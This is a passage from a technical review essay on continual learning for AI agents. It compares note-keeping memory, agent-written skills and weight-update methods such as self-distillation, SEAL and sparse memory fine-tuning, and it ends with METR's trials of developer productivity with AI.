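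The gains appeared between trials. With corrections, Mistral Large solved 9 tasks in the first trial and 23 in the fourth, and Sonnet 5 went from 26 to 48. Agents without memory solved about the same number in each trial. The researchers' company makes the memory system they tested, and they ran each condition only once.

One could object that the agents were just storing answers, since they saw the correct actions and then met the same task again. Tablan and colleagues reply that the simulated customer behaves differently each time, so the agent must recognise when a rule applies. That is a fair reply, and the experiment does show an agent learning to handle cases that recur. But the results also suggest that lessons from one banking task helped little with others. In the first trial, an agent working on a late task could already use lessons from most of the earlier tasks, yet it did about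 as well as an agent without memory. The researchers attribute this to the tasks having little in common.

The notes also helped a different model. With Sonnet 5's complete set of notes, Mistral Large succeeded in 28.9% of attempts, more than with its own. This was partly because its own store had started empty, but even in its fourth trial with its own notes it solved only 23.7% of the tasks. The weaker model's notes also raised Sonnet 5's success rate from 24.8% to 31.4%. Being able to reuse notes matters to an employer who expects to change models, because what a model learns in its weights is much harder to transfer. But reuse may not always help. The researchers cite earlier work in which one model's notes left another worse off than no notes.

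### When notes make an agent worse

*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) compares ways of keeping notes during a stream of tasks. Agents that rewrote their notes after new experience reached 43.2% accuracy. Agents that could only add notes reached 50.0%, and agents that kept raw records of their work reached 76.6%. In the clearest case, an agent became worse at the problems its notes came from.

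The paper attributes this to repeated summarising. A model may group experiences that don't belong together, or turn a lesson from a few cases into a general rule. The next update starts from the faulty version, so the errors build up. For example, if a lesson has a 98% chance of surviving each rewrite intact, it has a 36% chance of surviving 50 of them.

Keeping every record solves this for a while, but six months of records would not fit into the context windows of current leading models. The system must then pick out the relevant records or summarise them. *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of agent memory, also reports that letting the store grow without limit harms performance because errors spread through it. Li and colleagues suggest linking each rule to the events behind it so that an agent can recheck the rule later, and KEEL already does something similar.

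Agents also have trouble writing skills. In *SkillsBench* (2026), skills that people had selected and edited raised success by 18.2 to 24.8 points. Skills the agents wrote for themselves lowered it by 8.1 to 11.5 points compared with having none. The agents often ignored these skills, and when they used them, they sometimes committed confidently to a mistake. *SoK* (2026), a survey of skills, concludes that the main difficulty has shifted from generating skills to checking them before they enter the library.

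*SWE-Skills-Bench* (2026) tested 98 published skills for software engineering and found no detectable effect for 92 of them. Four improved results and two made them worse. The most harmful skill cut the share of tests passed from 83.2% to 66.2%. *SWE-Skills-Bench* suggests that when a task needs only a small part of a skill, the rest can interfere with the work.

An average can hide this harm. Suppose one set of skills fixes 15 tasks and breaks 5, while another fixes 10 and breaks none. Both have a net gain of 10, but an employer might well prefer the second, because people don't expect to recheck work that an agent was already doing correctly. *The Regression Tax* (2026) argues that researchers should count broken tasks separately. It adds that a skill can affect an agent that never opens it, because the skill's short description stays in the agent's instructions.

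*Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (2026) uses controlled comparisons to trace failures and extra costs to the skills an agent loaded, and cites earlier findings that irrelevant text distracts models. According to *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026), skills fail when an agent retrieves the wrong one, uses it in the wrong situation or follows it too rigidly. They also fail when the task needs a new approach, and a better library wouldn't help much then.

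### Whether stronger models gain more

Stronger models usually score higher without memory and also gain more from it, but the gains don't grow steadily with ability. Fan and colleagues' results show both patterns. The last column gives the gain as a share of the tasks that the agent failed without memory.

| Model | Without memory | With KEEL | Change in points | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
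| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.6% | 65.7% | +6.0 | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.0% | 65.7% | +21.7 | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44.0% | 61.4% | +17.5 | 31% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.8% | 44.0% | +4.2 | 7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.3% | 28.9% | −8.4 | None; failures rose 13% |

Among the Claude models, the larger ones gained much more from keeping notes, and Haiku did worse with notes than without. Fan and colleagues think weaker models may misread their experience when they write notes and misapply the notes later. But GPT-5.6 Sol started well ahead of Opus 4.6 and gained much less. Having fewer failures left to fix doesn't explain its smaller gain, because it also eliminated a smaller share of them.

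Learn2Play Bench shows a similar pattern across more models. In OpenCode, the six models with the highest average scores improved by 17 to 25 points, and the other five by 9 to 16. The comparison is partly circular, because improving quickly raises a model's average. But subtracting half of each model's improvement from its average gives a rough starting level, and the same six models still lead. Newer models don't always improve more. Gemini 3.5 Flash improved by 19.8 points, while its successor, Gemini 3.7 Flash, improved by only 10.7.

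For the bank agent, corrections raised the success rate of the stronger model, Sonnet 5, by 14.9 percentage points and that of Mistral Large by 10.6. Mistral Large gained more as a multiple of its starting rate, 2.6 times against 1.6 for Sonnet 5. Percentage points are the better measure for an employer, who cares how many more customers the agent serves correctly.

None of these comparisons isolates scale, because the models also differ in their training. The results are consistent with a minimum level of ability below which notes help little. Above that level, differences in training and harness seem to matter about as much as general ability.

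### The case for waiting for better models

The essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that long contexts and good notes can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. After each task, a model would write a few short notes that stay in its context window, such as "this company prefers German", and longer documents it can look up. Its author thinks this works only moderately well today because such notes are hard to write. The model has to judge what it knows that a fresh copy of itself would not, and how that copy will interpret the notes.

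In a hypothetical example, a context window of a million tokens has 500,000 free for notes. An agent that did ten tasks a day and wrote 1,000 tokens about each would fill this space in 50 days. By then its developer might have released a better model, which could compress the old notes and continue. If the agent wrote only 1,000 tokens a day in total, the space would last 500 days.

The essay also proposes using RL to train models to write better notes. One copy of a model would finish a task and write notes, and fresh copies would then use them on similar and unrelated tasks. The reward would depend on how well all the copies did, with a penalty for long notes. The author calls this an untested sketch. The training would need tasks that a developer can repeat and grade, so Patel's grindability problem applies here too. But because the aim is to teach note-taking as a general skill, a developer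 could train on simulated jobs without simulating each employer.

Several of the test results support the essay. Opus 5 learned nearly as well from written lessons as from full records, though Kimi K3 and GPT-5 Mini mostly did not. Good notes written by people can also help a model a lot, as the curated skills in SkillsBench did. In Trainee-Bench, hints from people raised GPT-4o's score on a set of hard tasks from 0.24 to 0.83. These hints were specific to the tasks, so they show only that the model could use the right information once it had it. This suggests that the weak point is working out and writing the lesson, which the essay proposes to train.

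*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) also argues that agents can learn continually without weight updates, but says that current agents can't reliably improve over long deployments. The results on faulty memories and self-written skills support this. The differences between GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.6, and between the two Gemini models, give some reason to doubt that general progress will fix the problem without targeted training.

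One reader of the essay objected that notes can't provide deep skills. The reader argued that a model can learn the rules of chess from its context but can't become one of the world's best players by reading about games. The author replied that a model could write down its mistakes and improve over many games, if it were good enough at understanding them. This is close to the disagreement over Byrnes's linear algebra textbooks, and these tests don't settle it. Learn2Play Bench scored at most ten plays of each game. The *Continual Learning Exam* let agents keep their notes through all 120 tasks but didn't measure how much the notes helped.

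The case for notes is therefore strongest for facts, preferences and procedures, especially when someone clearly tells the agent what it did wrong. Much office work is like this. For skills that people acquire only through long practice, the essay offers a plausible forecast but no measurements.

### Simulated workplaces and real ones

Feedback is much better in the simulations than in most jobs. The bank agent always received a correct verdict, and the *Continual Learning Exam* showed agents which part of a checklist they had failed. An editor may get only a vague remark from Patel or a late, ambiguous reaction from the audience, so an agent that learns well from a checklist may learn little in that job.

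The simulations also cover only a short stretch of any one job. Five assignments or two days in an office can't show whether an agent would be better at the job after six months. The simulations may underestimate how much an agent could learn from hundreds of similar tasks, since real jobs are more repetitive than most benchmarks. But they would also miss errors that build up slowly as the agent rewrites its notes.

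Absolute scores are a poor guide to performance at work, partly because researchers choose tasks that are hard for current agents. The *Continual Learning Exam* uses authentic files, including duplicates and contradictions, but every item on its checklists is designed to have one clear answer. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated office lacks the complicated dependencies between tasks of a real one. Comparisons within a test are more likely to carry over to real work. For example, if an agent does worse with its own notes even when feedback is perfect, an employer has little reason to expect the notes to help when feedback is poor.

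An employer could directly measure how much an agent's notes improve its work. Every month, two copies of the agent would receive the same new assignments, one with all its notes and the other with none, and someone who didn't know which copy had the notes would judge the work.

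## Experiments that write experience into the weights

An agent that keeps notes has to find and reread them for every new task. If training put those lessons into its weights, it could use them without looking them up, and it might acquire skills that nobody can write down. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights but tends to damage older abilities, and in Lampinen's experiments it often left a model unable to draw simple conclusions from what it had learned. Researchers have tried several ways around these problems since 2025. Some results are good, but they come from models with about 1 to 14 billion weights, and mostly from short sequences of tasks.

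### A model that acts as its own teacher

Language models often do a task well with an example in their context and badly without one. Self-distillation uses this difference to train them. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, describe a version called SDFT (self-distillation fine-tuning), in which one model plays two roles. As the teacher, it has an expert's demonstration in its context. As the student, it has only the question. Training goes as follows:

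1. The student writes its own answer to the question.
2. The teacher goes through the student's answer. At each token, it gives the probability of every possible next token, taking the demonstration into account.
3. A gradient step moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.
4. The teacher's weights follow the student's gradually, as a running average, and training continues with the next question.

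The loss is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

loss = D_KL(π_θ(· | x) ‖ π(· | x, c)) = E[ log( π_θ(y | x) ÷ π(y | x, c) ) ]

Here x is the question, c is the demonstration and y is an answer the student generates. π_θ(y | x) is the probability of y under the student, which has weights θ, and π(y | x, c) is its probability under the teacher. The logarithm is positive when the student gives y a higher probability than the teacher does. E is the average over the student's answers.

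Suppose the model has to keep or cut a joke in one of Patel's videos. Without a demonstration, it gives "keep" a probability of 0.8 and "cut" 0.2. With Patel's edit of the scene in its context, it gives them 0.3 and 0.7. The loss is 0.8 × log(0.8/0.3) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.7), or about 0.53. Shenfeld and his co-authors got the best results with the divergence in the other direction, which weights the logarithms by the teacher's probabilities. Here that is 0.3 × log(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 × log(0.7/0.2), or about 0.58.

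Ordinary fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce the expert's text, so the model gets no training in how to continue after its own mistakes. Self-distillation avoids this because the student generates the answers it trains on, including the bad ones, and learns from the teacher's probabilities how to continue from them.

Most of the experiments used a version of the open model Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights. On a test of choosing the right software tool, it succeeded 42% of the time alone and 100% of the time as the teacher. The teacher's score isn't surprising, since each demonstration was an example answer to the same question. But the researchers also read 50 of the teacher's reasoning traces and found that the steps were valid.

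The model then learned to use tools, answer chemistry questions and answer medical questions, in that order. With SDFT, it kept each skill while learning the next, but with ordinary fine-tuning, its performance on each skill dropped as soon as training moved on.

Shenfeld and colleagues also taught the model new facts from about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles on natural disasters in 2025. After SDFT, it answered 89% of direct questions fully correctly, compared with 80% after ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers and only 9% after continued pretraining on the articles. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, SDFT scored 98% and ordinary fine-tuning 80%. A model with the right article in its context did only slightly better than SDFT, scoring 91% on direct questions and 100% on indirect ones. These results are encouraging because Lampinen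 found that fine-tuned facts are hard to use flexibly.

Larger models benefited more from SDFT. On the chemistry questions, it did worse than ordinary fine-tuning in a model with 3 billion weights, but four points better with 7 billion and seven points better with 14 billion. This is probably because the teacher depends on in-context learning, which is weak in small models. Three model sizes and one task are limited evidence of a trend, but the explanation is plausible, and leading models are far larger than any of these.

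SDFT takes about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning and four times as long, and some old abilities still decline. The student also picks up irrelevant habits, such as opening an answer with "Based on the text..." when it has no text. *iSDFT* (2026) argues that this kind of training treats the teacher as the complete solution at every token, which it calls a "maximum-plasticity choice". That would help explain the stray phrases, because the student learns everything the teacher does, whether or not it is part of the lesson.

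The method also needs a good demonstration for each question, such as Patel's rewritten paragraph. A complaint that an edit feels slow would not be enough. Shenfeld and his co-authors leave noisy demonstrations and ordinary user conversations to future work. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) describes a related method that gives the teacher privileged information, such as the correct answer to a maths problem, but an employer can rarely supply that either.

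### Why a model's own outputs do less damage

Training is "on-policy" when the model learns from text it has just written. RL is usually on-policy, and so is SDFT. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared RL with ordinary fine-tuning on mathematics, chemistry and tool use, using a 3-billion-weight model. They also trained a 7-billion-weight robot model to pick up a can. Dozens of runs with different settings let them compare models that had learned the new task equally well. The RL-trained models kept nearly all their earlier abilities, while the fine-tuned ones lost a good deal of theirs.

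The explanation relies on most tasks having many right answers. Suppose a model gives right answer A a probability of 40%, right answer B 10%, and wrong answers 50% in total. RL rewards A and B equally, so it can eliminate the wrong answers and keep the ratio between the right ones, which gives 80% and 20%. The divergence of the new probabilities from the old ones is log 2, or 0.69. If an expert wrote B every time, ordinary fine-tuning on those answers would push the model towards B alone, with a divergence of log 10, or 2.3. Both models would always be right, but the second would have changed much more.

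The paper proves that, under certain conditions, RL with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the solution closest to the original model. It also finds that divergence from the original model on the new task predicts forgetting on old ones. In small image-classification networks, this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while the size of the weight change explained at most 58%. In language models, the divergence explained 71%. The proof and the prediction use the divergence in opposite directions, but in the small networks both directions predicted forgetting well.

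Two further experiments support the idea that reduced forgetting isn't unique to RL. In the first, the researchers worked out which correct labels were closest to what an image network already predicted, and fine-tuned it on those. It forgot even less than with RL. In the second, they trained a language model only on its own correct answers, with no penalty for wrong ones, and it forgot about as little as with full RL. When they used a method that penalised wrong answers but took its text from other sources, the model forgot about as much as with ordinary fine-tuning. The last two results contradict a suggestion by Song Lai and colleagues that models forget less with RL because they learn from mistakes.

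These results qualify Kalajdzievski's finding that forgetting depends almost entirely on how well a model has learned the new material. He used only ordinary fine-tuning, and a model trained with a different method can learn the material equally well while forgetting less.

But on-policy training protects old abilities by changing the model as little as the task allows, and some lessons require a big change. RL can't reward an answer the model never gives. Self-distillation partly solves this because the demonstration can make new answers likely, but Shenfeld and colleagues found it difficult to use self-distillation to turn a model that answers directly into one that reasons step by step. *RL's Razor* leaves open why a larger divergence damages old knowledge and whether the relationship holds in leading models.

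### Study material that the model writes itself

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, trained a model to rewrite new material before updating its weights on it, much as students learn from a lecture by rewriting it as notes. Their method, SEAL, has two loops. In the inner loop, the model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", such as a list of facts that follow from the passage. A copy of the model trains on the self-edit, then answers questions without seeing the passage. In the outer loop, the model writes several self-edits for each passage, and the researchers fine-tune it on the ones whose copies answered best. Over time, the model should learn to write self-edits that are better training material.

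The table shows how often a 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model answered correctly after different kinds of training. In the last column, the model learned 200 passages in one run.

| Training material | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the model's own notes, before SEAL | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
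| Passage and the model's own notes, after SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage alone taught the model almost nothing, which matches the poor result of continued pretraining in the SDFT experiment. A model can learn from a few hundred words in context, but it seems to need the same content in many forms to learn it through gradient steps. Two rounds of practice at writing notes then raised the model's score on single passages by 7.3 points. Its lead over GPT-4.1, a much larger model, was only 0.7 points on single passages, but 4.4 points when it learned 200 passages.

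Zweiger and his co-authors also tried SEAL on ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, with a model of 1 billion weights that chose its own training settings from a menu. The model proposed five sets of settings for each of eight test puzzles, and 72.5% of these sets led to a correct answer, up from 20% before the outer loop. They had picked puzzles that this small model could solve with the right settings, so the result measures how well it chose settings and is weak evidence about performance on ARC in general.

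The main failure was forgetting. As the model learned one passage after another, its accuracy on the earlier ones gradually declined. The outer loop is also slow, because testing one self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds. A round with 50 passages and five self-edits for each would take two to three hours if the tests ran one at a time. Every passage also needs a set of questions with known answers. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write these questions itself while the passage is still in context, but they haven't tried this.

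SEAL is narrower than its name implies, because the model controls only the training data and some settings, while people set the rest of the procedure. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up that uses an 8-billion-weight model, has the same limits, though it notes that a self-edit could in principle be any program that improves the system.

SEAL partly supports Patel's idea of a model that rehearses on practice problems it makes itself, because it shows that a model can learn to prepare useful training material for itself. But in SEAL, people set the test that the model prepares for. An AI editor that rehearsed at night would also have to simulate Patel's audience, and if the simulation were wrong, it would get better at pleasing viewers unlike his real ones.

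### Changing only a few of the weights

Training does much of its damage by changing weights that the model also uses for other things. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, a Meta paper, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) try to store each lesson separately. They replaced part of one layer in a model with 1.3 billion weights with a memory of a million slots, each storing 1,024 numbers. For each token, the model looks up a small number of slots, much as attention looks up earlier text.

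Training only the slots that a new fact uses was not enough to prevent forgetting, because some of those slots do general work such as handling grammar. The researchers therefore gave each slot a score, using a formula that search engines apply to words in documents:

score = (slot's share of all lookups for the new fact) × log( (N + 1) ÷ (n + 1) )

N is the number of batches of ordinary text used for comparison (1,000), and n is the number of those batches in which the model looked up the slot. A slot looked up in all 1,000 scores zero, however much the new fact relies on it, because log(1,001/1,001) is 0. For a slot looked up in only nine, the second factor is about 4.6. Training then changes the 500 slots with the highest scores and no other weights.

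Researchers used a sparse method to train a model on 1,000 trivia facts in sequence, taking a gradient step on several paraphrases of each. The model's score on a different set of general questions then fell by 11%. It fell by 71% when they trained a LoRA adapter instead and by 89% when they trained all the weights, although neither alternative taught the model more of the new facts. The comparison wasn't quite even, because the sparse method used a different training algorithm that suited it better. But it also caused less forgetting than the others when all three used the same algorithm.

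Patel's editor learns from a few hundred remarks, so a thousand facts is about the right quantity. It is less clear that what the editor learns is much like a set of facts. A model could store a sponsor's name in a few slots, but a sense of pacing may depend on weights throughout the network. Lin and colleagues concede that looking facts up in a document already works well for tasks like theirs. They hope the method will extend to skills such as coding, where it's harder to know what to retrieve.

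Existing models don't have these memory layers. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds them to models after pretraining, which would make the method easier to adopt. It again reports little forgetting, whereas full fine-tuning made the model much worse at solving maths problems.

### Gradient steps during use

In test-time training, a model keeps training while it runs, taking gradient steps on its input as it reads. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to make a model learn from a long text instead of storing it. The model's attention covers only the last 8,000 tokens. After about every thousand tokens, it takes an ordinary gradient step on some of its weights to reduce its error in predicting those tokens. A text of 128,000 tokens leads to about 128 updates, and by the end, whatever the model retains from the opening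 pages is in its weights. The updates change only one part of each layer in the last quarter of the model. Next to each part that changes, the researchers added a second one that stays fixed, to protect what the model learned in pretraining.

With 3 billion weights, this model benefited as much from longer texts as a transformer that keeps everything in its context, as measured by next-token prediction. At 128,000 tokens it was also 2.7 times faster, because its computation per token doesn't grow with the length of the text. A model can predict the next token well and still lose many details of the text, and this loss is an accepted tradeoff of the design.

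Ordinary pretraining optimizes weights to predict well as they are, whereas Tandon and his co-authors simulated the later updates during pretraining and optimized the weights to predict well after them. In a toy network without attention, updating during use barely helped after ordinary pretraining. After the modified pretraining, the network did almost as well as one with full attention. This gives a reason to doubt that bigger models will become easy to update without being trained for it, since the usual training objective doesn't reward it.

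However, the model loses what it learned from each text, because it starts the next one from the same initial weights. In the scheme by Pacchiardi and colleagues, this kind of learning behaves like learning in the context window, even though it takes place in the weights.

### Parts that change at different speeds

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares current language models to people with anterograde amnesia, who remember their distant past but can't form new long-term memories. In a transformer, the contents of attention change with every token, while the rest of the network never changes after training. The Google researchers regard these as the two extremes of a range and propose adding parts that update at rates in between.

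Their model, Hope, has groups of weights that update at different intervals. Suppose one group updates every thousand tokens, a second every 100,000 and a third every ten million. If Patel asks for shorter introductions, the first group adapts within minutes but may soon lose the preference as it updates on other work. The second changes less often, so it still retains some of the preference a few days later, and the model can partly recover what the first group lost. Only patterns that persist for months have much effect on the third. Hope also learns the rule for some of these updates, whereas in other models the developer chooses it.

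The Dwarkesh Podcast essay of June 2026 makes a similar point about people, who have no clear separation between fixed parameters and temporary activity. Lampinen writes on Infinite Faculty that changes in the connections between brain cells can last from milliseconds to a lifetime. He thinks AI may need several learning systems that work together at every timescale. The evidence from brains is only suggestive, since language models already do many things differently from brains.

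Hope kept most of one rare language while it learned another, which is encouraging, but a sequence of two is very short. Hope is also harder to adopt than SDFT, because a company can apply self-distillation to a model it already has, whereas Hope requires a new kind of network. Companies are unlikely to spend hundreds of millions of dollars pretraining one without better evidence that it works at that size.

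### How far the sequences go

One of the longer sequences of whole tasks comes from *In-Cell Learning* (August 2026). Companies often release models with rounded weights, so each stored number stands for a small range of values. The paper's method keeps every update inside these ranges. If a stored weight of 0.3 stands for anything between 0.25 and 0.35, training can move it to 0.34 but not to 0.36, and rounding it again gives back the number in the original file.

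An 8-billion-weight model learned six tasks this way and, at the end, retained between 92.8% and 122.7% of what it had first learned on each earlier task. The most effective ingredient was rehearsal, an old technique that mixes in material from earlier tasks. In one comparison, it raised retention of the first task after five later updates from 19.3% to 84.8%. The ranges also limit how much a model can learn, and the paper says that its method does not eliminate forgetting.

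The table sets the main methods side by side.

| Method | Largest model tested | Sequence | What the sequence measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-distillation (SDFT) | 14 billion weights (7 billion for the sequence) | 3 skills | Retention |
| SEAL | 7 billion | A series of passages | Retention, which declined |
| Sparse memory fine-tuning | 1.3 billion | 1,000 facts | New facts learned and old abilities kept |
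| Test-time training | 3 billion | One text of 128,000 tokens | Prediction of the next token |
| Hope | 8 billion | 2 languages | Retention |
| *In-Cell Learning* | 8 billion | 6 tasks | Retention, with rehearsal |

An employee might handle several hundred assignments in six months. The only sequence of that length in the table consists of single facts, and the sequences of real skills stop at three or six. Errors too small to notice after three updates could be serious after 300. If each update erased 1% of what remained of an earlier skill, the model would keep 97% of that skill after three updates and 5% after 300.

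### Learning the next task faster

Lampinen's main worry, which retention doesn't address, is that language models are poor at using what they have already learned to learn new things faster. He calls this ability cumulative learning, and *Continual Learning Exam* traces the goal back to research in the 1990s. Lampinen observes that models have trained on an enormous number of tasks but can't reliably learn an unfamiliar field as efficiently as that training would suggest.

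A simple measure compares an experienced model with a fresh copy:

savings = 1 − (examples needed after earlier tasks ÷ examples needed by a fresh copy)

Suppose an AI editor that has already worked for four podcasts needs 150 corrections to learn the taste of a fifth, and a fresh copy needs 200. The savings are 25%. A method could retain everything it learned from the first four podcasts and still have savings of zero. The papers on SDFT, SEAL and sparse memory fine-tuning measured what their models learned and retained, but none compared how quickly an experienced model and a fresh copy learn something new.

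Some of the results come close to showing a model that gets better at learning as it learns. SEAL's model practised writing notes on one set of passages and afterwards learned more from passages it had never seen. The preparation in test-time training has a similar effect. In both cases, though, the model becomes a better learner during a training stage that developers run beforehand, and learning about one passage after that doesn't make it better at learning the next.

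The 122.7% figure in *In-Cell Learning* means that the model ended up better on at least one task than when it first learned it. Learning later tasks may have helped, but the model also kept rehearsing the old material, so extra practice is a simpler explanation. In the Zyphra experiment, earlier languages did give larger models a head start on Vietnamese, though of less than about 2%.

Lampinen sees two possible ways forward. The existing pieces may be enough if developers combine them, so that a system writes notes and inferences, retrieves them when they are useful, and later distils them into its weights. He thinks expense is often the obstacle to this, and that it will shrink because the model size needed for a given level of performance keeps falling. Alternatively, the separation between learning in context and learning in the weights may itself be the problem, in which case something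 more like Hope would be necessary. He also mentions systems that prepare for future tasks as they learn, for example by practising tasks they might meet later. This resembles Patel's idea of rehearsal and might produce savings, but Lampinen presents it as a direction for research.

### Whether regular retraining is enough

A much simpler way to get experience into the weights is to collect records of a model's successful work, add them to the training data and release a new version every month. The blog post *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* argues that this would produce very good programming agents but could not fully automate jobs. (Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and the final adjustments.) The post distinguishes a world model, which is general knowledge of how things work, from a world state, which is knowledge of how things stand now. Monthly retraining improves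 the world model, but the world state exists only in the model's KV cache and is lost when the cache is discarded.

The distinction is useful. That viewers dislike long introductions belongs to an editor's world model. That episode 40 is waiting for a sponsor's approval belongs to the world state, and it will be out of date long before the next release. But the post overlooks a third place for such information. In the formal definition that *Continual Learning Exam* uses, a learner consists of its weights θ and a retained state s, and each experience can change either:

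(θₙ, sₙ) → (θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁)

Notes and files are part of s, so a system could record the state of each episode every day and leave general lessons to the monthly update. The author's deeper objection is that people compress their experience continuously over a lifetime, keeping their memories in order and in more detail where they matter. Notes currently do this poorly, as the tests of agents showed, so the objection has some force but isn't decisive.

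Retraining also has advantages that the post doesn't mention. Successful records come from a recent version of the same model, so they are close to what it would write anyway. If *RL's Razor* is right, training on them should cause little forgetting. Developers can also test each version before releasing it. But SEAL and SDFT both suggest that training on raw text teaches a model very little about any one document. A developer who simply added six months of Patel's correspondence to a huge training set would probably get a model that had learned hardly anything about him. The developer would need to rewrite the records in many forms or use a teacher model that has them in its context.

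By the usual definition, this is continual learning for the company's line of models, which would slowly gain skills while keeping old ones. It would count for Patel only if the new version retained his own corrections among those of millions of other customers.

### Scaling or a new idea

None of these experiments counts as scaling in the narrow sense, because they all change the basic method. SDFT and SEAL change what the model trains on and how. Sparse memory, test-time training and Hope also change the network. Behrouz and colleagues say that adding layers might not improve a model's ability to adapt quickly and learn continually. SDFT would probably count as scaling in Amodei's broader sense, which includes any training objective that keeps working at larger sizes.

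Sceptics want more than a better fine-tuning method. Patel wants a model that learns from a few hundred remarks, many of them vague, but SDFT still needs a set of good demonstrations. Sutton wants every component of an agent to keep learning. Hope comes closest to this, and its several learning speeds resemble his plan to give each weight its own step size. But it too learns mostly from human text, which he considers the wrong source.

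In these papers, much as with earlier barriers, a new method was necessary but worked only once the model was large enough. With 3 billion weights, self-distillation did worse than ordinary fine-tuning, so a team limited to models of that size would have had good reason to abandon it.

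## Evidence from deployed systems

People already use frozen models for a lot of paid work. If the models' main limitation is that they can't learn on the job, they should do worst in jobs that depend on experience nobody has written down. Programming is a good first test because models already do much of the work at some companies.

### Programming with frozen models

In February 2026, Amodei told Patel that models were writing 90% of the lines of code at Anthropic. Patel had just pointed out that, in one sense, compilers, the programs that turn code into machine instructions, already write all the lines of software. Amodei agreed that line counts are a poor measure of productivity and called his own figure "a very weak criterion". He listed harder ones, such as models writing all the code, or doing 90% of an engineer's tasks from start to finish, including setting up computers, testing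 features and writing memos. He said that even if models did all of today's tasks, engineers could move on to managing the models. Patel replied that he had not yet seen a flood of new software.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, coding agents in the company's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. Running time doesn't measure value, and people still chose what to research. But frozen models are clearly useful to the researchers who delegate work to them.

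Amodei's explanation is that a codebase already contains what a new engineer would have to learn. OpenAI's experience partly supports this. Its staff report that agents are very good at fixing problems with the company's internal research systems, which no public text describes. Several teams held office hours to help researchers with such problems, but attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. The agents may have found what they needed in internal code and documents, though OpenAI could also have trained them on its own code, which most employers can't do.

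The success of AI systems at programming doesn't show that written memory is enough, because programming also has automatic tests, plenty of training data and tasks that a developer can repeat. A law firm may keep equally thorough files, but it has no automatic tests for legal arguments. If models did much worse at legal work, a lack of feedback would be a more likely cause than a lack of memory. Programming projects where experienced people know things that the code doesn't record are more informative than a comparison with law.

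### Developers who already knew the code

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR ran. Sixteen developers listed real tasks from large open-source projects they had contributed to for five years on average, and the researchers randomly decided whether AI was allowed on each task. The developers completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

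The researchers estimated the change in working time as

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

and adjusted for the difficulty of the tasks. S was +19%, so the developers took longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five: excessive optimism about AI, the developers' familiarity with their projects, the size of the projects, unreliable output and unwritten project knowledge. One developer said that AI often behaved like a new contributor. Another said that a particular line had to stay for compatibility with older software, and that it was very hard to give the model this kind of context. Patel made a similar complaint about his video editor.

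The evidence for unwritten knowledge comes only from developers' accounts, though. The researchers measured unreliability more directly. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the model's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output, which would be about 11 minutes on a task that took 119 minutes with AI and 100 without it. Some of this checking was probably necessary because the model didn't know the project, so the two causes overlap.

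Developers also slowed down more on tasks they knew well. This could be because the model lacked their knowledge, or because someone who can make a change from memory has little to gain from any assistant. The trial is therefore stronger evidence that people benefit from learning on the job than that the model's lack of such learning caused the slowdown.

In preliminary tests on some of the same projects, agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet often wrote the main part of a change correctly but left out documentation and important tests, or broke formatting rules. Developers can write down all these requirements for a model to read at the start of a session. An agent that ignores written requirements needs to be more reliable, whether or not it can learn from experience.

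### What changed in the second trial

METR (2026) began another experiment in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. The developers submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 projects, and many now used agents such as Claude Code and Codex.

| Developers | Period | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 16 | February to June 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
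| 10 who returned | From August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new | From August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero, so the data don't prove that AI saved time. METR thinks the true saving was probably larger, because the people and tasks that would have benefited most were missing from the study. Some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to report their time accurately.

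A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), puts the speedup between 5% and 25%, depending on the tasks and developers. Its author also combines some of these estimates into a figure of 20%, but deliberately uses values that favour a high speedup and doesn't offer the result as a best guess.

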